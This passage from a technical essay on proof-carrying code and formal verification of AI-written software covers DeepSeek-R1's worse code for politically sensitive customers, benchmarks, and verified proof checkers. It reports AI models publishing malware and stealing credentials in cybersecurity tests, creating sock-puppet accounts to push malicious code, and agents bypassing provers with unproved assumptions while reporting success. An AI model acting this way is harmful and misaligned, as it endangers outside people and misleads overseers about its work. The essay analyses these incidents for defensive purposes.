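for all texts *b* and *b*′. Nobody needs to prove how the model will respond to a report in order to guarantee this. It is enough to run the sorting agent on a system that shares no credentials or files with the release process. This does nothing for a project that lets an agent fix the reported bugs, because the reports are then supposed to influence the code.

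### The DeepSeek-R1 test

An agent's code may also be worse for some customers than for others. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested this with DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security. Each prompt began by telling the model that it was an assistant that generates code, and most added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The phrases had no bearing on the tasks. With 121 versions of this opening and five attempts at each combination, every model in the study received

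50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

A second language model rated how vulnerable each answer was. A human analyst independently rated 85 of the answers, and the model's ratings were 91% accurate on whether the code was vulnerable.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when no phrase was added to the prompt. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". The company also found significantly worse code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer.

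In a larger task, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The model built a sign-up form and an administration page but no working login, so anyone could open the administration page and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, but it found milder flaws in a website for a football fan club.

The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Each opening received 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time, so a few such differences would be expected among 120 phrases. CrowdStrike does not say whether it corrected for this. The results for several politically sensitive groups point in the same direction, which is more convincing than the single largest number. Errors by the rating model are unlikely to explain the pattern, unless that model also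 judged code more harshly when it mentioned these groups.

The experiment does not establish VentureBeat's claim that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance". CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's positions may have unintentionally led it to associate certain names with something negative, and then to perform worse whenever they appeared. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow matter changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Alternatively, the code that appeared alongside these names in the training data may have been worse. Separating these explanations would require comparing versions of the model from before and after the political training.

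The customer does not need to know which explanation is right. For the Uyghur website, a suitable policy would require, for every request *r* to the administration page,

the site answers *r* ⇒ *r* comes from a logged-in administrator.

The site that DeepSeek-R1 built violates this rule, so no valid proof could accompany it. But the rule doesn't cover password storage, and in 35% of its attempts the model protected passwords badly or not at all. The customer would need a second rule for how passwords are stored.

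### A malicious package from a misconfigured test

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published real malware on PyPI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

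In one of these runs, the model Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and published it so that the company would install it. This was slopsquatting with the roles reversed, because a model registered a missing package name that it found in someone else's instructions.

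The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to enter more of the company's systems.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and did not reconsider. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of its models pursued a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It concedes that Mythos 5 fell "short of ideal behavior" in going to such lengths. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has invited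 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to review the transcripts.

The victims could have protected themselves without knowing any of this. They installed a package from a stranger and let it run with access to their credentials. A scanner has to run suspicious code to study it, so it cannot simply reject code that lacks a proof. It needs a sandbox with no real credentials.

### The British test of August 2026 and GPT-6 Astra

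On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed a similar incident. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

This time, according to OpenAI, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but not what the agents could use the internet for. The institute considers this omission a possible cause of the incident.

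In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It proposed a change to the code, then created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse it. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, adds that the model left instructions for other coding agents. The technical report, as the programmer Simon Willison quotes it, says these attempts failed and caused no known real-world harm. The report leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

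The second account played the same part as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, the suspected sock puppets who had urged Lasse Collin to accept help with XZ. A volunteer under such pressure has to judge whether the people writing to him are genuine, and an agent can invent more people with almost no effort. If the project required a proof that each change obeyed a fixed policy, endorsements would not help the attacker pass that check. But most projects have no such policy, and the maintainer would still have to decide whether a harmless change was worth having.

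GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, behaved similarly in simulated tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it attempted supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Independent evaluators ran the tests, which put no real project at risk, and OpenAI describes them in the model's documentation.

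In the same documentation, however, OpenAI says that in its own tests Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and set off about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving the outside findings out of its launch announcement. Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can keep to its limits in routine programming and still break them in a hacking exercise, where the shortest way to the goal is through somebody else's software.

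### Error, manipulation and a model's own aim

A coding agent can add a malicious dependency because it made a mistake, because an attacker misled it, or because it was pursuing an aim its user did not share. All three produce the same line in the project's list of dependencies. Even openpaw-graveyard's full code history does not show whether the agent was deceived or only did what its user asked.

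None of the incidents clearly shows a model with an aim of its own. In the Anthropic and UK AISI tests, the models used unapproved means to pursue the goal they had been given. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The cause matters less to the person whose credentials the package steals than to the company that trains the model, because a misleading prompt, a successful deception and a bad aim need different repairs.

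A proof checker takes the code, the policy and the proof as input, and its result does not depend on why anyone wrote the code. This is useful when a model produces the code, because the model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour. Mythos 5, for example, described its plan as unacceptable and then carried it out.

Motive affects how good the policy has to be. Suppose the policy has a gap that lets through one harmful program in a million. A model that makes random mistakes will rarely hit it, but a model that searches for the gap, either because someone manipulated it or to complete its task, may find it quickly. Honest compilers never exploited the false rule in Special J, but an agent can write machine code directly and try thousands of variants in an afternoon.

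## AI agents that write code with proofs

Writing a proof by hand can take far more work than writing the program itself. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with 10,000 lines of code and about 480,000 lines of proof. Coding agents can now write both the program and the proof, and in 2026 they did so for projects of tens of thousands of lines.

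### The loop between agent and prover

The agent starts from a task description or a published standard. It writes a specification, a program and the annotations that a prover needs, such as loop invariants, and then runs the prover. If the prover cannot confirm a step, it reports that step, often with an input that breaks the program. The agent revises its work and runs the prover again.

Suppose an agent needs the midpoint of two array positions *a* and *b*, where 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, on a machine whose largest whole number is 2³¹ − 1. It first writes (*a* + *b*)/2. The prover rejects this because the sum can be too large, for instance when both positions are 2³¹ − 1. The agent changes the formula to

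*a* + (*b* − *a*)/2,

in which no intermediate result exceeds *b*, and the prover accepts it. The agent could also have satisfied the prover by adding a precondition that *a* + *b* must not exceed 2³¹ − 1. The function would then have a valid proof, but callers could no longer use it for large positions.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using this loop to build security software at the German company secunet. The agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language suited to formal proof. The tool GNATprove turns a SPARK program into proof obligations, which resemble Necula and Lee's verification conditions, and passes them to automatic solvers. Philipp began with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. After each project, the agent wrote what it had learned into a skill file for the next one. The solvers failed on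 two kinds of obligation, so the agent proved those in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

### What GNATprove confirmed

The collection has about 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove confirmed all 49,280 of its proof obligations.

| Software | Lines | Obligations | Main property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
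| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correct results for hashing, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange; mostly just no run-time errors for the rest |
| VPN key exchange (IKEv2) | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| Secure web connections (TLS) and chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Correct parsing; no run-time errors in the code that handles signatures |
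| SSH remote login | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map (a lookup table) | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correct results |

"No run-time errors" means the program never overflows a number, accesses memory outside an array or reads a variable before setting it. This rules out many common vulnerabilities, but not a backdoor like Thompson's.

The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much the proofs guarantee. The four network programs in the middle of the table make up 55% of the code but only 19% of the obligations. The hash map, which a person wrote along with its specification, makes up 2% of the code but 10% of the obligations.

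Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from a single program, FrodoKEM, a key exchange meant to withstand quantum computers. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, a ratio of 40. Including the time spent on review and on the skill file lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", and it does not measure the time saved on proofs that a program's results are correct, which are usually harder.

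FrodoKEM, the SSH program and ML-KEM (another quantum-resistant scheme) together took only about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. But a consumer who wants to confirm the proofs has to rerun GNATprove, which takes hours for the whole collection. Necula and Lee's kernel, by contrast, checked a finished proof in milliseconds.

### Defects outside the specification

FrodoKEM's encoding routine packs a message into a table of numbers. The agent's version always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The routine never overflowed or accessed memory outside its array, so GNATprove reported no errors. The smallest version passed the official test vectors, which are inputs published with their correct outputs. Only the test vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

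The SSH program had a fault in the way it computed encryption keys. After two machines agree on a secret *K*, the standard defines each key as

HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ *s*),

where ‖ joins pieces of data, *H* is a hash of the key exchange, *X* is a letter that distinguishes the keys, and *s* identifies the session. The agent swapped *H* and *X*. The handshake still succeeded because it depends only on *H*, but the first encrypted packet came out wrong in a test against OpenSSH. Two copies of the agent's program would have made the same swap and understood each other, so it took a test against somebody else's program to reveal the fault.

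A specification containing this formula would have ruled out the swap, if its author had copied the standard correctly. In this project the agents wrote both the specifications and the code, so the same misreading could appear in both. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications.

GNATprove does not cover timing leaks either, so Philipp added two timing-leak testing tools to the loop and made the agent treat a suspicious result as a failure. Passing these tests does not prove that the code is free of timing leaks.

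The agent sometimes tried to get around the prover. In its first version of ML-KEM, it could not prove some obligations, so it inserted a command that makes GNATprove assume a statement without proof, and then reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and prohibited the command in the skill file. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from proof. Banning all such exclusions would not work, because code that handles network sockets legitimately needs them, so Philipp continued to rely on human review.

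### Benchmark scores since 2025

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models succeed at "vericoding", their word for writing a program and its proof from a given formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust) and tested models on the 10,868 that passed quality checks. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to a solver, whereas a model working in Lean has to construct more of the proof itself.

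The model fills in the missing code and proof. A scoring program checks for known ways of cheating, runs the verifier and returns any errors, usually allowing five attempts. Some Lean tasks also have tests that the model never sees. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Difficulty varied widely within each language. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that 44.2% of the tasks in one Lean subset were solved by at least one of nine models, compared with only 12.9% of the Lean tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers.

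VERINA, also from 2025, is a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks that tests the writing of code, specifications and proofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best initial score for proofs as 4.9%, or about nine tasks. Later in 2025 the company Harmonic resolved 183 tasks, proving 160 of the benchmark's statements and showing that another 23 were false. In October 2026 Ganguly and colleagues reported that their system, EasyProver, had resolved all 189. It is built around Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and its agents can delegate parts of a proof to further agents, with more than 300 of them used for the hardest proofs.

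The researchers then made harder tasks by having an agent write Rust solutions to programming puzzles and translating them into Lean, keeping all the details of machine arithmetic and loops. Given half an hour per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases and 31.0% of those about explicit contracts between a function and its callers. Some of the unproved statements may be false, so its success rate on provable ones could be higher.

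VeriContest is a set of 946 Rust problems published in May 2026. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites the first results for GPT-5.5, which wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems but supplied a proof for only 13.95%, even when it was given the code and the specification. Scores are lower when a system has to do the whole task from the problem's description. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report that their system succeeded in 7.79% of attempts on 687 of the problems, compared with 5.51% for the best previously published result.

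### Specifications that demand too little

A proof does not restrict a program's answers if the postcondition is always true, as it was for Necula and Lee's packet filters. If no input satisfies the precondition, even a program that does the opposite of what the consumer wants can have a valid proof.

Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate definition of the right answer. The example in the model's instructions had no postcondition either, so the model was not cheating by leaving them out. Dafny had confirmed that the programs were well-formed and would finish, much less than most people mean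 by "verified".

A postcondition can also be present and still be too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number *r* in a list *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and its postcondition is only *r* ≥ 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The correct postcondition is

(*r* = *a*ᵢ for some *i*) ∧ (*a*ᵢ ≤ *r* for every *i*).

Vempaty and colleagues required every program in their own system to refer to a separate definition of correctness. Even so, 11.48% of the verified programs failed hidden tests in one set of Rust exercises, and 14.82% failed in another. Faulty specifications are the likely cause, although wrong tests or errors in the tools could have the same effect.

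One remedy is to test the specification on wrong answers before using it. For example, a specification for finding the largest number is too weak if it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. Such tests find only the mistakes that someone thought to check for. The consumer should also prevent the agent from changing the specification. In the harder tasks by Ganguly and colleagues, one agent writes the statement, the system freezes its text, and another agent may supply only the proof.

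### A proved specification and an unproved program

A proof can also be about something other than the program that runs. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, had ChatGPT write a simulated online bank in Python and deliberately did not read the code. Let *B*(*a*) be the balance of account *a* before a transfer, and *B*′(*a*) the balance afterwards. The main property is that the bank's total stays the same:

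Σ *B*′(*a*) = Σ *B*(*a*).

A transfer subtracts an amount from one account and adds it to another, so the two changes cancel. The same proof still applied after Farchi added scheduled transfers and the program grew from 106 lines to 265.

The proof covers the transfer rule in the specification, and Farchi acknowledges that nothing establishes that the Python program follows this rule. The simulation also compares the totals before and after each transfer. They always matched in his runs, but this check covers only the transfers that took place. Proof-carrying code avoids the gap between specification and program because the consumer derives the formula to be proved from the code it received.

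Even a program that followed the rule perfectly could let a customer steal. When ChatGPT rewrote the specification in a formal notation, it left out the condition that the source account must belong to the user who makes the transfer, an omission Farchi found by reading. Money that a thief moves to her own account is still in the bank, so the total does not change and the proof remains valid.

The proof has a gap because it treats the source and destination as different accounts, which the specification never requires. Suppose an account holds 100 and its owner transfers 30 to the same account. If the program calculates both new balances, 70 and 130, before storing either, the account ends up with whichever it stores last instead of 100. ChatGPT wrote the proof as ordinary mathematical prose, and Farchi checked it by reading. A proof checker would have rejected the cancellation until someone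 added the condition that the accounts differ.

### Assumptions, placeholders and axioms

Most verifiers let a programmer put off part of a proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Lean prints a warning. A new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, is easier to overlook because the proofs in the file look complete. If a programmer writes assume(false) in Verus, the verifier treats everything after that point as unreachable and accepts any claim about it.

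Agents have used these shortcuts. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites AlphaVerus, whose model learned to pass the verifier with `assume(false)` when no filter stopped it. In another system, AutoVerus, a filter rejected 12% of the candidate proofs as unsafe.

A consumer can audit a proof's assumptions automatically, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those from imported files. Ganguly and colleagues use a separate program, Lean Comparator, rather than relying on the agent's own report of success. It compiles the finished file, rejects any "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and allows only axioms from a fixed list.

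Some convenient proof methods also enlarge the trusted computing base. In a project to verify SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, agents wrote Lean proofs, some of which settle large calculations by running compiled code. According to Philipp, the consumer must then trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step of a proof.

### Faulty checkers and proofs of the wrong problem

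Verus and GNATprove depend on solvers. When a solver reports that a formula has a solution, anyone can insert the values and check. When it reports that there is none, which is the answer a safety proof needs, it has to supply a certificate, a list of steps that lead to a contradiction. Consider four conditions on two statements *x* and *y*, where ∨ means "or":

1. *x* ∨ *y*
2. *x* ∨ ¬*y*
3. ¬*x* ∨ *y*
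4. ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*

If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true and condition 2 would make it false, so *x* must be true. But then condition 3 makes *y* true and condition 4 makes it false, so no solution exists. A good certificate names the conditions used at each step, so the checker never has to search.

Philipp's agents found faults in several tools that do this checking. One of them, drat-trim, reads a number that starts with a zero as octal, so it takes 010 to mean 8. If a formula requires *x*₈ to be true and *x*₁₀ to be false, with the 10 written as 010, drat-trim treats both variables as *x*₈, finds a contradiction, and accepts a proof that no solution exists. An honest programmer is unlikely to write 010, but an agent that tries many variants until one passes might.

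A new solver called Sundance produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. Its input added the constraint *x* = 1, removed it and then added *x* = 2. Sundance ignored the removal and proved that *x* cannot have both values. A checker therefore has to confirm that the proof is about the problem the consumer posed. Philipp also describes cases in which the widely used solvers z3 and clasp wrongly reported that no solution existed. Most of the maintainers he contacted in November 2026 fixed or confirmed the faults within days.

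### Checkers that agents wrote and verified

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a system intended to trust neither the agents nor the solvers. Agents wrote all the code and proofs, mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. The specifications were the only part a person reviewed.

For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They wrote one in Isabelle/HOL and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the claim is true. They wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the sets of false certificates that each checker would accept because of some undiscovered fault. A consumer who requires both checkers to agree accepts only the false certificates in

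*F*₁ ∩ *F*₂,

which are those that fool both. Different tools verified the two checkers, which makes a shared fault less likely. But nearly all the agents used the same model, and those who wrote the Rust version had read the Isabelle version, so both could contain the same misunderstanding.

Verus relies on z3, so the agents modified z3 to supply certificates. Their checkers certified all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 programs, in about the time Verus took to verify the programs. The 20 programs were the three Rust checkers and 17 examples from Philipp's work, so the result does not show how well the method would cover other people's code. The first stages of Verus's translation from Rust still have to be trusted, and Philipp knows of three faults there that let a program prove a false statement.

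The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the checkers. A person has to review only the specifications, which came to 5,084 lines, about 4% as much. The user also has to trust roughly 8,500 lines of code for reading input and printing results, which no person reviewed. Second implementations and automated tests cover most of this code. Each program comes with a list of everything the user still has to trust.

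Independent review was still necessary, although other agents did much of it. They reviewed the rules for one translation step six times and found serious errors in the rules on four of those occasions, although the automatic validation had reported complete success each time. In another test, a checker whose final messages had been swapped printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. It still passed verification because the proof covered its decision but not the message it printed. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of message.

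Philipp also planted faults. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary scripts that protect the specifications and look for shortcuts missed some faults. He closed six gaps, and the repeated tests found no further failures. The scripts still run under the same user account as the agents, so they might not stop an agent that tried to disable them.

The specification itself allows sabotage. It requires accepted certificates to be correct, but does not require the checker to accept every correct certificate. A checker that rejected valid certificates after a secret signal would satisfy it, just as a packet filter that hid an attacker's traffic could satisfy Necula and Lee's policy.

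### What has become cheaper

Philipp argues that if even part of the saving he reports holds up, formal verification will no longer be a luxury. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications. The evidence suggests that proofs now take much less labour to write, at least for small functions and for ruling out run-time errors, but it is much thinner for whole applications. None of Philipp's network programs has a proof that its protocol is secure, and most of the vericoding tasks involve a single function. Farchi points out that a constant total is an unusually convenient property to prove, and he leaves open whether his method would work as well for security.

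Methods without AI can also reduce the work of proving code correct. Iammongkol and colleagues designed a small language for rules about who may access a server. A 245-line specification produces about 4,000 lines of C, and an automatic solver proves that this code enforces every policy the language can express. An administrator can therefore change the rules without a new proof. In exchange, the language omits features such as wildcards in web addresses, and the proof does not show that the administrator's rules are sensible.

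The remaining human work is mostly deciding what to prove and checking that the specification captures it correctly. For FrodoKEM and SSH, a reviewer can compare the specification with a published standard. Many npm packages have only an informal description, so their maintainers would first have to decide what the code should do in undocumented cases.

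## Proposals for agents to exchange code with proofs

If coding agents can produce proofs with little effort, they can also attach proofs to the code they give each other. Necula and Lee proposed something similar in 1998 for mobile agents, which are programs that move from one computer to another and run there. A traveller's agent might visit the computers of several airlines, compare fares and report the cheapest. Each airline would be running a stranger's machine code next to its own database.

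### Mobile agents in 1998

Necula and Lee wanted the host computer to verify that an agent was safe before running it, without an interpreter or run-time checks. They used the same method as for the packet filters, but with a wider policy. Besides ensuring memory safety, the policy could limit which data the agent read and how much of the host's resources it used, and require the agent to respect the boundaries around the host's data structures.

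A limit on resources shows how such a policy works. Suppose an airline allows each agent 200,000 instructions. The verification-condition generator can add an imaginary counter *c* that goes up by 1 with every instruction, and require *c* ≤ 200,000 throughout. Consider an agent that executes 50 instructions to get started and 12 more for each fare it reads. If *i* is the number of fares read so far and *n* the number in the database, its loop invariant is

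*c* = 50 + 12*i* ∧ *i* ≤ *n*.

If the airline's precondition guarantees at most 10,000 fares, the counter never passes 120,050 and the proof succeeds. Without that guarantee, the agent has to test *n* before it starts. The counter exists only in the proof, so it doesn't slow the agent down. A rule like this excludes agents that run forever, which the packet-filter policy could exclude only by banning loops.

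The policy protects the airline but not the traveller. The airline controls the computer, so it could change the agent's memory to make the agent report the airline's own fare as the lowest.

### Skills for sale between strangers

In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala applies the idea to AI agents that do not trust each other. The title refers to the film whose hero learns kung fu by having it loaded into his brain. Agents could similarly pass on skills as pieces of code, and sell their best improvements even to competitors.

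The receiving agent would need a component that decides whether to accept a skill, which Chlipala calls the Skeptic, and another that fits the skill into the agent's existing software, which he calls the Archivist. The Skeptic would check signatures and also have a proof checker. Chlipala wants each skill to remain a separate module so that the agent can replace it quickly and people can still see how the agent's software is put together.

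Chlipala claims that the buyer then doesn't need to trust the source. This is right for the properties in the buyer's policy, provided that the checker and the rest of the trusted computing base are sound. But it isn't enough to make the market work. A buyer also wants to know whether a skill is worth its price, and nobody can prove that a program translates poetry well. The buyer's checker also needs the code to confirm the proof, so a dishonest buyer could keep the code without paying.

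He also claims that a proof can do things a sandbox cannot, and that choosing the specification remains hard. A sorting routine is a good test of both claims because what it should do is well known.

### A sorting routine from a stranger

Suppose a purchasing agent gets a sorting routine from another agent. It gives the routine a list of bids *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and receives a list *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ, which should contain the same bids in order from lowest to highest.

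An isolation specification might let the routine read the first list, write the second, use some working memory and do nothing else. A routine that sends the bids to a rival would violate this specification, but one that receives 5, 3, 7 and returns 5, 7, dropping the lowest bid, would satisfy it.

Functional correctness is supposed to deal with wrong answers. The obvious specification is that the output is in order:

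*b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *m* − 1.

But 5, 7 is in order. So is an empty list, which has no neighbouring numbers to compare. Requiring *m* = *n* excludes both, but a routine could return 0, 0, 0. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, 3, 3, 3 still passes. The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Let count(*v*, *a*) be the number of times the value *v* occurs in list *a*. Then the specification must add

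count(*v*, *b*) = count(*v*, *a*) for every *v*.

Now only 3, 5, 7 is left. The same holds for any list of plain numbers, because the smallest number must come first, the next smallest second, and so on.

Real bids come with suppliers' names, which gives the saboteur some freedom again. If two suppliers both bid 300, either order satisfies the specification. The routine could always put a favoured supplier first when bids are tied, and an agent that takes the first entry would then choose that supplier. Requiring equal bids to stay in their original order prevents this, but it lets whoever arranges the input decide the ties.

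The specification also covers only how the output relates to the input. A routine could sort perfectly and still send a copy of the bids to a rival, so the buyer needs to isolate it as well. The specification doesn't limit the running time either. Insertion sort, a simple method that moves each number left past the larger ones, makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons on a list in reverse order. For a million bids, that is about 500 billion comparisons, which take more than eight minutes at a billion a second. Good methods need about 20 million comparisons for the same list.

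The remaining style of specification concerns secrets that leak through timing. Insertion sort makes three comparisons on four bids that are already in order and six if they are in reverse, so someone who can time it learns something about the bids. A saboteur could do this deliberately by making the routine pause whenever a particular bid is in the list. Let *T*(*a*) be the running time on list *a*. The policy

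*T*(*a*) = *T*(*a*′) for all lists *a* and *a*′ of the same length

excludes both leaks. A routine can satisfy it by making the same comparisons whatever the data. For three numbers, it compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, and puts the smaller number first each time. The list 7, 5, 3 becomes 5, 7, 3, then 5, 3, 7, then 3, 5, 7. A list already in order goes through the same three steps. The proof also has to assume that the processor takes equally long over each step whether or not it swaps the numbers.

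A routine that always returns zeros can meet this timing policy, so the policy does not ensure functional correctness. It also does not cover the electrical and magnetic emissions that Chlipala mentions, which can leak secrets even when a computer's timing is constant.

### What a sandbox can do if the consumer checks the answer

Chlipala is right that a sandbox alone cannot establish functional correctness. But an agent that buys a sorting routine can run it in a sandbox and check each answer by comparing neighbouring numbers and counting how often each value occurs in the input and output. This takes little time compared with writing a proof. If an answer fails the check, the agent discards it and uses its own routine.

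A proof offers more than checking the answer when the answer is hard to check. For example, if a routine reports that a database contains no fraudulent payments, the buyer may have to search the whole database again to confirm it. A proof also offers more when the routine's timing could reveal a secret, because checking the answer would not detect the leak.

### Four designs for AI systems

Several groups have adapted proof-carrying code to AI systems, attaching the proof to different things. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applies it to code that a language model suggests to a programmer. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies it to skills that agents download. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for every action an agent takes. As an alternative to proofs, *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*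 (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a trusted program that compares each of the code's effects with what the user requested.

| Design | What the consumer checks | Who sets the policy | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | A proof about suggested code | The programmer, from a ready-made list | A prototype, tried on one task |
| Metere | A skill's scripts and its requests to use tools | The skill's author declares the permissions | Software with 53 unit tests and a demonstration skill |
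| Ciliberto and colleagues | A proof about each action | The two parties to a contract | Theorems and proofs in Lean, with a worked example |
| Hu and colleagues | Each command to a device, at run time | Whoever deploys the software | A design, without an implementation or measurements |

### Suggested code with a proof of file safety

In September 2023, GitHub's assistant Copilot completed a function that should have read a user's public key, but its code read the private key. Kamran and colleagues use this example to explain why a programmer might want a guarantee with each suggestion. They assume most programmers will not write formal logic, so they offer a list of rules to choose from, such as a ban on opening sensitive files. Their tool turns the chosen rule into preconditions on the functions that open, read and write files, and the model has to prove that each call satisfies them.

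They tested it on a weakness called path traversal by asking GPT-4 to write a function that adds a file name to the directory /home/user/documents/. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one level", so if a stranger supplies the name ../../../etc/passwd, the result points to the system's list of user accounts. GPT-4's ordinary Python version simply joined the two parts. Given the preconditions, it produced a Dafny version that passed verification on the first attempt. Queries cost about 11 cents each on average.

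The new function passed because GPT-4 gave it preconditions, including one that the file name contains no dangerous pattern. The function still just joins the two parts, and its caller has to ensure that the name is safe. This is sound within a Dafny program, because the requirement moves up from caller to caller until it reaches the code that receives the name from outside, which has to test it. If unverified Python code called the function, nothing would enforce the precondition and the attack would work as before.

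Kamran and colleagues checked that the preconditions did not contradict each other by having Dafny try to prove a false statement inside the function, which is possible only if no input satisfies them. They translated the chosen rules into preconditions by hand, so the programmer has to trust that translation.

A ready-made list of rules saves the programmer a lot of work, but it can contain only rules that make sense for many programs, such as "Never go up a directory." It would leave out "Put each patient's report in that patient's folder," so a program that mixes up two patients can satisfy every rule on the list.

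### Skills that stay within their declared permissions

In Metere's design, a skill comes with a list *D* of capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and the aim is to show that the skill uses no others. This resembles the policy *E*(*P*) ⊆ *L* for npm packages, but a skill can act directly through its scripts or indirectly through English instructions, which can lead the language model to request an action.

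Without running the scripts, an analyser computes every effect they might have. It assumes that a script that runs text as code could do anything, so a skill containing one fails. The model's requests all go through a dispatcher, which refuses any capability outside *D*. Metere doesn't try to predict these requests, and the dispatcher would restrict a malicious skill however its prose influenced the model.

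A further step searches possible sequences of requests for one in which something changes without a matching approval in the log. With ten capabilities, each request has 11 possible outcomes, counting refusal, so there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences of eight requests. The published software tries them all. But Metere gives 100 requests as a typical number between run-time checks, and 11¹⁰⁰ has 105 digits. Metere expects a solver to handle sequences of that length without trying each one. For longer sequences, the system relies on the run-time check.

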